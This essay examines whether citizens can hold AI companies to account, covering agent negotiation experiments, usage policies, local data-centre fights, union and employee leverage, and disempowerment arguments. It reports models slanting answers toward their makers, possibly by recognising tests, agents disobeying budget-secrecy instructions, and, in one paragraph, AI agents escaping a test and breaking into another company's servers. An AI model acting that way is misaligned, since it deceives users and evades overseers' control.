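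A large company can already hire better lawyers than its customers can. But its lawyers are people, and Kulveit points out that an individual can sometimes outsmart them. Companies also lose information and decide slowly because they have to divide their thinking among many employees. AI could remove both limits, and Kulveit bets that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". Even if everyone used the same model, a company could give all its agents one goal and have them share everything they learned. Residents' agents would start with different goals, since one household may care most about noise and another about electricity bills.

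Powerful groups can already buy tools for coordinating supporters. *Puppets or partners?* describes LogiVote, which writes a different comment for each supporter to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. A tool that helps tenants organize could equally help a developer mobilize people who want a data centre built.

Krier expects good agents to become so cheap that wealth will matter little, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents in the meantime. But agents, unlike phones, negotiate with each other, so a resident's agent could be excellent by today's standards and still lose to a better one.

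A reader who replied to Kulveit thought that agents with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. This would help residents who already agree, but it would not necessarily help those who disagree to settle their differences. Another reader proposed that the government assign every citizen an equally powerful agent and have them debate under fixed rules, like a huge parliament. That would remove the advantage of wealth inside the debate, but it would also put the government, one of the most powerful parties, in charge of everyone's representatives.

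Kulveit thinks that personal agents would help somewhat, but that people also need a state committed to empowering them. Krier sees a related difficulty, because no outside court can force a government to keep its side of a bargain. He hopes that automated audits and public records of deals would make cheating riskier for officials. Voters, judges or organized groups would still have to act on those records to punish anyone.

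### What happens when unequal agents negotiate

Kulveit's research group cut back its experiments on unequal agents for lack of money, but others have run some. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had models haggle over the prices of real cars, electronics and houses. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more as buyers and earned 7% to 14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same roles. These figures come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed successfully.

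Weaker models also made expensive mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its budget in nearly 12% of cases. Many buyers' agents readily revealed their budget, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Some sellers then asked for that amount, even when it was above the list price, and got it. An agent for the residents could make the same mistake by telling the developer how much noise the residents would accept. The best current models are much more capable than any in this experiment, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

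Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the marketplace in which employees' agents traded real belongings, secretly compared two models. In two of its four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45, with an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

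People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so users could not make up for a weaker model that way. Anthropic sells both models and has some interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth its price, but its results fit those of Zhu and colleagues. Residents might also find it hard to tell when their agent has done badly, because they would see the noise limit it won but not the stricter one a better agent could have won.

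In these markets, either side could walk away from a sale. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, tested something closer to a petition, in which one agent asked for money and the other had $100 and instructions to keep it. Over 1,049 negotiations among fifteen agents, which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave up, while which agent was asking explained only 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Asking on behalf of a group instead of one named person made no meaningful difference to the amounts. The agents that lost least tended to refuse the first request.

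The agent asking for money had no leverage, and asking more skilfully helped it very little. A thousand residents who want quieter cooling fans but cannot delay the data centre's permit are in much the same position. The experiment is more encouraging for residents who have something to withhold. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on the behaviour of two agents that never lost, which cut its loss rate from 95% to 1%. Even a cheap agent might therefore learn not to give up a right of appeal too easily.

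### Whom does the assistant serve?

An agent can also fail its user by serving someone else. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish platform agents, which a platform company controls and designs to serve its own interests, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. An agent advocate is supposed to work like a lawyer who represents one side, while a platform agent is an intermediary that can take something from both sides.

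Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default. Large technology companies already have the users and data, want a return on what they have spent on AI, and can buy or undercut smaller rivals. An agent that handled most of someone's online life would know them well enough to steer them. It would also be hard to replace, because a new agent would have to learn about them from scratch. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. *The Coasean Singularity?* suggests that much depends on whether agents can work across platforms or only within one. For example, a firm is unlikely to supply an agent that helps 201 of its own customers carry out the pledge to leave.

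Krier is more optimistic because he thinks people will be able to switch agents very easily and will quickly abandon any that don't serve them. But to do that, they would have to notice that their agent was serving them badly, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not. Switching will also be harder if the company that runs the agent keeps everything it has learned about the user. A law requiring companies to let people take this information to a competitor would make Krier's prediction more plausible.

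Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent advocate will be loyal, that a company could start with advocates and later change its mind, and that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet often failed. They suggest independent clearinghouses that would check agents' transactions for fraud and collusion. People could also tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability. This might protect a shopper, who can buy elsewhere, but a resident cannot choose which agent the council uses.

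Access to loyal agents may be unequal too. *Agentic Inequality* distinguishes between inequalities in whether people can get an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. A property developer could have a hundred agents search planning law and test different offers, while a tenant has only one. The advantage would shrink if the developer's agents were so similar that they kept producing the same ideas. Tenants without a lawyer or experienced neighbour to turn to would probably rely most on their agent and lose most if it made a mistake or stopped working.

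### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Companies can limit civic uses of their assistants without making the assistants disloyal to their users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban everyone from using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. People can get help with a speech they will give themselves, but not with personalized campaign emails, even if someone checks each one.

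If the town held a referendum on the data centre, the residents' association could use ChatGPT to plan its meetings but not to write a different email for each street. A letter to the council about a planning application does not seem to be campaigning by this definition, but it might count as lobbying, which OpenAI does not define in either document. OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes submissions without human review in areas such as housing and law, which could rule out an assistant that files planning objections on standing instructions.

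Anthropic once had an even broader ban, which prohibited users from advocating any political position or trying to influence officials' policy decisions. It appeared to cover a tenant's letter to a councillor. Anthropic later announced that it was revisiting these restrictions. As of late November 2026, the rules for all users in its *Usage Policy* no longer contained a general ban on lobbying or campaigning, but they still prohibited fake grassroots campaigns, hidden sponsorship and mass messaging of officials that conceals its artificial origin.

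These changes gave users more freedom, but Anthropic decided on them and could reverse them. OpenAI lists fourteen revisions to its policies since February 2021. Both companies can also agree to different terms with powerful customers, while a residents' association would normally get the standard ones. OpenAI can make exceptions for approved partners and gives national security work as its example, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with some governments.

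Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor how people use their models, and Anthropic has automated systems and a team of investigators looking for abuse around elections. This monitoring could help stop someone from forging hundreds of letters, but an association planning a campaign against an AI company may also be typing its plans into a system that the company monitors. Anthropic can suspend users if it suspects a violation, and OpenAI can withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. OpenAI allows appeals, but an appeal may come too late for an association that loses its assistant the day before a hearing. Users therefore depend on the companies' restraint, though these policies are not evidence that either company has spied on its critics or cut them off.

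### Do models favour their makers?

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) provides direct evidence that some models are biased towards the companies that made them. Finke and Casper published their hypotheses and methods in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was.

A simple average would be misleading, because some models are more positive about everything and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper's method corrects for both. Suppose that xAI's models average 0.55 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on other stories, where 1 is the most favourable score. Suppose also that other companies' models average 0.40 and 0.50 on the same two sets. The bias is then

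(0.55 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.15,

which is about what Finke and Casper estimated for xAI.

| Company | Estimated bias towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
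| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

*How much more favourably models discussed their own maker's controversies, from Finke and Casper.*

The evidence of bias is strong for the first four companies, and there is no clear sign of it for the other three. In one of the most favourable answers, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended keeping the subscription to a customer who complained that Anthropic had taken more than a month to resolve a billing problem. A single answer like this could be reasonable advice. The bias became clear only when Finke and Casper compared thousands of answers, so an ordinary user would have little chance of noticing it.

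At all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model was the least biased. The companies may be improving their models, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test and behaving differently.

Finke and Casper could not tell why the bias exists. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or cause the bias by accident, for example by training them on employees' writing. A model might also develop the bias without any such influence. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models linked the company that made them with "good" in word-association tests, but the preference changed when the researchers gave them a different identity. Models told they were the fictional "Kingo" preferred Kingo's fictional maker. At least some of the bias may therefore come from telling a model who it is.

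The bias also varies with the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to judge a social media post and estimate the chance that systems like them would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI.

The companies' published rules for their models discourage this kind of bias, but not very directly. OpenAI's September 2025 rules, which Finke and Casper quote, barred models from steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Anthropic does not want Claude "to privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users", but also wants it to be cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation. Finke and Casper see a tension between the two aims. The second concerns harm from Claude's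 own actions, so it need not stop Claude from discussing bad news about Anthropic frankly, though a model might apply it too widely. Finke and Casper found nothing from Google about conflicts of interest in Gemini, whose answers showed no clear bias in their test. They recommend that companies explicitly tell their models to be impartial about their makers.

None of these studies tested whether a model writes a weaker objection to a data centre that the model's own maker will use. The known bias is more likely to matter earlier, when a resident asks whether the company behind the project can be trusted. As an easy precaution, the resident can also ask a rival company's assistant.

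### How much would open models help?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for others to download. People who run a copy on their own computers don't have to send their plans to the developer, and the developer can't change that copy or take it away. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think open-weight models are probably essential for agent advocates.

A downloaded model can still be biased. DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public, showed the second-largest bias in Finke and Casper's test. But users who download a model can keep testing the same copy, and someone with the right skills can retrain it.

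Licences may still restrict what people do with an open model. Kapoor and colleagues expect Meta and Google to forbid using their models for agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which must follow their government's content rules. Groups also cannot freely use the leading closed models to train their own assistants. OpenAI prohibits using its models to train substitutes, and Anthropic requires permission.

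An open model can be a strong negotiator. DeepSeek-R1, the strong model in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison, was open-weight, as were some of the weaker models it beat. But it was far larger and needed hardware few households could afford, while the smallest of its opponents could run on a good home computer. Residents could rent a server, which would make them dependent on another supplier, though one easier to replace than the maker of a closed model. They could also share the cost through an association. As *Agentic Inequality* points out, publishing a model's weights still leaves an advantage with those who have more computing power and expertise. For example, the data centre's developer could run a thousand copies of the same model the residents use.

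## What has constrained AI companies so far?

Users need some leverage, however well their assistant negotiates. Premise 4 is that leverage over those who control AI has to come from organized power. If so, most of AI companies' concessions should have gone to lasting groups. Some did, but residents of several American towns stopped data centres with little organization, and an investor and a rival firm have each got their way against an AI company without any movement behind them.

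### Local fights over data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the industry won only one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

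Opponents of data centers had been winning for months before the vote. They blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks the opposition. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The dollar figures overstate these victories because they combine cancellations with delays, and a developer who gives up on one town may build in another.

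Residents have unusual leverage over a data centre because the developer often needs the council's permission, and councillors need residents' votes. In Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, North Carolina, developers proposed a project that would have funded half the city's budget. Meetings overflowed, and Mayor John Higdon said emails, texts and calls ran "999 to one against". He told Fortune (2026) that any council member who supported the project "would no longer be in office". Higdon told the developers that they faced unanimous defeat, and they withdrew in October 2025 before the council could vote.

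The Matthews case counts against the claim that separate messages lack power (premise 2). The messages worked because the mayor took them as a forecast of the next election. Attending a meeting takes more effort than sending an email, so the crowded meetings probably helped make that forecast believable.

### Where two of the campaigns came from

In Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, opposition to a proposed data centre grew out of an existing association, SGV Progressive Action. The group had formed around 2020 to work on racial justice, and it took up the data centre when members heard about it in November 2025, according to Resilience. The 250,000-square-foot building would have stood 500 feet from homes. In L.A. TACO's *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026), Andrew Yip, one of the group's organizers, credited its success to an "existing network of volunteers".

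Social media helped the group reach people it didn't know. Steven Kung lived about 1,300 feet from the site but learned of the project only when his husband showed him one of the group's posts, according to LAist. By then, the plans had been with the city for about two years. Kung joined a new group, No Data Center Monterey Park, which organized teach-ins and canvassing drives.

The campaign also ran an online petition, Action Network's *No Data Centers in Monterey Park*. According to its updates, hundreds of residents attended a council meeting on 21 January 2026. After more than five hours of public comment, the council approved a 45-day moratorium, and the developer later withdrew. Voters then banned data centres throughout the city by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another public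 vote can lift the ban.

Opposition to a proposed data center in Greenleaf, Wisconsin, began online. Jayne Black, who lives less than 12 miles away, created a Facebook group that more than 2,000 people joined in under two days. Members wrote to the village board and met in person to learn how to make effective public comments. The developer cancelled the project in late January 2026, according to UpNorthNews' *This Wisconsin mom fought back against proposed data center construction* (2026).

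Black was also a field organizer for Moms Clean Air Force, an anti-pollution group, so the victory may not be due to quick online mobilizing alone. Although Greenleaf had no association ready to fight the data centre, Black knew how to run a campaign. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents met through social media and learned to organize afterwards, according to Fortune.

A local fight can also produce an organization that continues after the fight ends. Black is now campaigning for zoning rules or a moratorium, so that residents don't have to start again when the next developer arrives. Schlossberg, a Virginia campaigner, failed to stop Facebook from building next to her property a decade ago and now leads a non-profit that opposes further data centres, according to Fortune (2025).

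### When residents lose

Organized opponents do not always win. In Tech Policy Press' *xAI's Memphis Neighbors Push for Facts and Fairness*, an organizer recalls that campaigners in South Memphis had fought industrial pollution for years before Elon Musk's xAI arrived. The company still built a gas-powered data centre there.

Even a council's refusal may not be final. The township of Saline, Michigan, voted 4–1 against a $16 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle, but the project's backers sued and construction has begun, according to the unsigned *Data Center Opposition Playbook*. A refusal protects residents much less if their council cannot afford to defend it in court. Opponents in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, had more expert help, from Southern Environmental Law Center lawyers and Harvard air-pollution researchers, and in April 2025 the county refused to rezone land for a gas-powered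 data center, according to Grist's *This rural community fought one of the country's biggest gas-powered data centers*.

| Place | Who opposed the data centre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California | An existing racial-justice group and a new campaign | Developer withdrew and voters passed a ban |
| Greenleaf, Wisconsin | A new Facebook group, started by a trained organizer | Developer cancelled |
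| Matthews, North Carolina | Residents who filled meetings and sent messages | Developer withdrew before the vote |
| Pittsylvania County, Virginia | A few residents, with outside lawyers and scientists | County refused to rezone the land |
| Saline, Michigan | The township's own board | Backers sued and began construction |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Long-established pollution campaigners | xAI built the data centre |

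*Six local fights over data centres.*

These cases show that residents can sometimes win without an older association. They don't show how often each kind of campaign wins, because reporters are more likely to write about a dramatic victory than an unnoticed petition. National groups are also joining in. A photograph with Mural's (2026) essay in *Harvard scholar* shows members of Food & Water Watch at a protest in New York State. Mural predicts that the backlash is only beginning.

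AI assistants have played a small part. In Carbon County, Pennsylvania, a night-shift logistics worker runs an opposition page alone, with no budget, and uses AI to write for communities that "cannot afford a Philadelphia law firm", according to People's Tribune's *Accept Personal AI Use but Oppose Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). The page might not exist without AI, so here AI added to opposition rather than replacing it. But a page run by one person stops when that person gets tired, and this one has no money for a lawsuit like the one in Saline.

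### What the writers' strike won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, has won some of the most detailed limits on AI in any workplace. Before its 2023 strike, it proposed that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over*. The writers then went on strike for 148 days, according to Rutgers.

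The contract that ended the strike still lets studios use AI, but it protects writers' pay and credits. Under the terms in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI does not count as a writer. A studio can't give a writer an AI-produced script and pay only the rewrite fee. It must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI, and it can't make them use AI. The studios also agreed to meet the Guild to discuss their plans for AI. Comparing these terms with the original offer of annual meetings gives a rough measure of what the strike achieved, though the writers were also striking over pay and staffing.

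The writers had leverage because the studios still needed their labour, and the Guild was decades old. Digital tools contributed little to their success. The Guild did use an online form to collect comments on AI and copyright from over 400 members for the US Copyright Office, but only after the strike, when the writers had already won their contract. Lin and Ganz value the contract fight partly because it gave members practice in using collective power.

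The two sides agreed on the next contract much more easily, reaching a deal in April 2026 after about three weeks (Fortune, 2026). Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the 2023 terms and adds one about training. If a studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the studio does not have to agree to pay.

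That is a modest gain, perhaps partly because the Guild's main aim, judging by its summary, was to rescue its health fund. It won $280 million in new contributions to the fund from the companies, while members accepted higher costs. A union has limited leverage and has to choose which demands to use it on. The deal may have come quickly partly because the studios knew from the 2023 strike that the writers could stay out for months.

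The Guild has much less power over the companies that build AI. Its contract binds studios, a few of which belong to AI developers such as Amazon, but writers can't strike against OpenAI. So the Guild lobbies and supports other people's lawsuits. In October 2026 it joined two briefs backing The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. If the newspaper wins, writers may benefit from a case they did not start or pay for.

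### When AI companies' own staff object

People who build AI models have more direct leverage, because the companies need their skills. OpenAI's employees used it in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

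The employees had no union and organized in a weekend. Microsoft's job offer largely solved their collective action problem, because nobody who resigned would be out of work. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. This is strong evidence that a group can use leverage without having built a lasting organization, but the employees did not use theirs to constrain an AI company. OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive as a check on the company, and the employees and Microsoft together defeated that check.

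A few employees acting alone are in a much weaker position. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

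OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

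OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the firings to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Outsiders therefore can't tell which account is right.

In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press. They say Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove her access, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, reported it within minutes. They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and they worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The signatures show that the three had sympathetic colleagues, but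 a petition puts much less pressure on a company than a threat by nearly all its employees to leave.

Some Google DeepMind employees have tried to influence the company individually, and others are trying to form a union. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying senior colleagues, and eventually the chief executive, to stop an AI deal with the Pentagon. Google signed it anyway. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's military contracts. A resignation puts little pressure on a large company if it can hire someone else.

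On 12 November 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind's British staff for a ballot whose result would legally bind the company. Union official John Chadfield said management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

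The organizers want staff to be able to refuse work they object to ethically, such as technology that would let armies automate killing. About 1,200 people may be able to vote (Steinhorn 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). If the organizers win the ballot and then a contract, that will be a good test of premise 4, because the company has already refused similar requests from individuals. But employees can sometimes succeed without a union. Waging Nonviolence's *10 reasons to resist AI*, an essay by a supporter, credits the No Azure for Apartheid campaign with forcing Microsoft to void a contract with the Israeli military.

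### Lawsuits, investors and rival firms

A lawsuit can constrain a company without many people taking part. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the company also faces more than a dozen private suits and says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

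In November, non-profits including Public Citizen filed a much more ambitious suit, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings about the dangers of AI from the companies' own leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Public Citizen resembles the staff-run advocacy groups that Skocpol described.

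These cases are too recent to show whether the courts will impose any limits, but an older case already has. Thomson Reuters, which owns a legal research service, sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used its material to train a competing AI tool. Ross shut down during the case and blamed the cost of fighting it. A federal court later ruled that the training was not fair use. Thomson Reuters had a good legal department and won that ruling without any public campaign. The Writers Guild and other unions filed a brief supporting the ruling in November 2025, after the court had decided.

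Microsoft's part in Altman's return similarly shows what an investor can do in a few days. These cases count against premise 4, at least in its strongest form. They are less comforting for anyone who wants AI companies to answer to the public, because Thomson Reuters was protecting its business and Microsoft its investment. Neither had any duty to act for people who live near data centres or worry about military AI.

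Competition can also weaken a constraint, because one company's refusal of a government's terms has less effect when a rival is willing to accept them. In Turner's account, the Pentagon tried to intimidate Anthropic, and Google later signed its own deal.

Attorneys general have a public duty, and most American states elect them. They may take up a case because they expect voters to approve, even if no organization has asked them to. That gives unorganized people some influence, though the officials choose which complaints to pursue and when to settle.

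### Why worry about AI has had more effect locally

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Voters who think AI is developing too fast have stopped many data centres but have not got Congress to slow its development.

The main reason may be that local opponents usually want an official to refuse permission, while national opponents need Congress to pass a law. Delay helps residents because a developer can't build without a permit, but at the national level it helps companies, which can keep training models while Congress debates. Residents can also vote on a data centre separately from other issues, as 41 communities did in November. The United States has no national referendum, so someone who thinks AI is moving too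 fast has to choose a candidate who also has views on taxes, immigration and abortion.

One person's effort also matters more in a small place. A canvasser who persuaded 20 people in Monterey Park would have changed about 0.17% of the 11,683 votes on the ban. In an election with 100 million voters, 20 votes would be 0.00002%. In Olson's terms, Δp is thousands of times larger in the town. Residents near the site expect noise and higher electricity bills, while the benefits of slowing AI would be shared by everyone.

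The companies and their backers can concentrate their money on national politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Few groups that want stricter rules can raise that much.

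AI companies also help write the laws. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A fairly small group of informed critics apparently got that promise without a mass movement, but they were reacting to a text that the company had written.

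Local victories do not add up to a national limit, because a developer can try somewhere else. If each of N towns would refuse a data centre with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − q^N.

If a developer can try 20 towns and each has a 90% chance of refusing, it still has an 88% chance of finding a site. The chance is lower if towns copy each other, and Data Center Watch thinks opponents now share a common playbook. Refusals also delay the developer and cost it money. But even a company that struggles to find sites can decide what its models do and who may use them, because zoning boards have no power over those decisions.

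A statewide ban on new data centres would rule out many possible sites at once. Legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first such ban.

Data centres are also becoming an issue in national elections. Trapnell reported that Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio in November after making data centres a central part of his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", according to Stanciuc. Subpoenas could force companies to reveal what they are doing, but Congress would have to pass a law to make them stop.

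## Would citizens keep their leverage if AI did their jobs?

If AI could have written scripts well enough in 2023, the Writers Guild could have held the same strike and won much less. People may therefore lose power over those who control AI because nobody needs their work any more. This could happen even where nobody had ever used an AI assistant for politics, so it competes with civic delegation as an explanation for the loss of power.

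### Why governments and companies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts with why large institutions treat people as well as they do. This is partly because people put deliberate pressure on them, through votes, strikes and boycotts for example, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content even when nobody is making demands. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

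Companies depend on people both to do the work and to buy what they sell. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does a job better or more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Strikes also lose force because employers can carry on without the strikers.

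A government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less to lose if its citizens are badly educated or unhappy. It also needs fewer people to carry out its orders. Rulers have always had to allow for the possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons that worked as intended would not refuse.

Culture used to spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and recommend material themselves, which makes such an ideology less dependent on its followers' survival. Governments could also use AI to shape opinion in ways that make it harder for people to coordinate.

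If voters tried to protect themselves by making the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues argue, people would depend on the government for their income just as the government was coming to depend less on them. The companies would meanwhile have more money to spend on lobbying. All of this could happen with companies and officials following ordinary incentives, without a conspiracy or an AI system that disobeys its makers.

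The argument is a series of plausible steps rather than a forecast based on data. It includes no estimate of how far governments' dependence on citizens would have to fall before they stopped listening to them. Nobody can observe a society that doesn't need human labour, so the closest available test is a government that needs little tax revenue from its citizens.

### What oil suggests

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger "the intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many scholars see in countries rich in oil or minerals. A rentier state lives largely on income from such resources. Its government gains little from building good schools, because the oil money will arrive anyway, and it can use that money to buy off or repress opponents. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives. They think the effect will be stronger because AI keeps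 improving, whereas oil runs out, and because AI could also replace soldiers and officials.

Not all rentier states neglect their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor around 1970 and later had similar resource income per person. By 2010, child mortality had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. So *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) exaggerates when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. One explanation for the difference is that Oman's rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

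Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it helps them gain it. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, analysed 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Autocracies that came to depend more on resource income were less likely to become democracies, but such dependence did not appreciably affect whether democracies survived. This is likely because citizens who can already monitor and remove their leaders can also control how those leaders spend the money. Norway is the usual example, since it had strong institutions before it found oil.

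Masi and Ricciuti (2019) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*. They compared each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of similar countries without an oil shock. After oil discoveries peaked, the oil countries' democracy scores averaged 8% lower than those of the comparison mixes. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change.

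Some researchers doubt that a general resource curse exists. Using data going back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo found no link between resource reliance and authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies late in the twentieth century.

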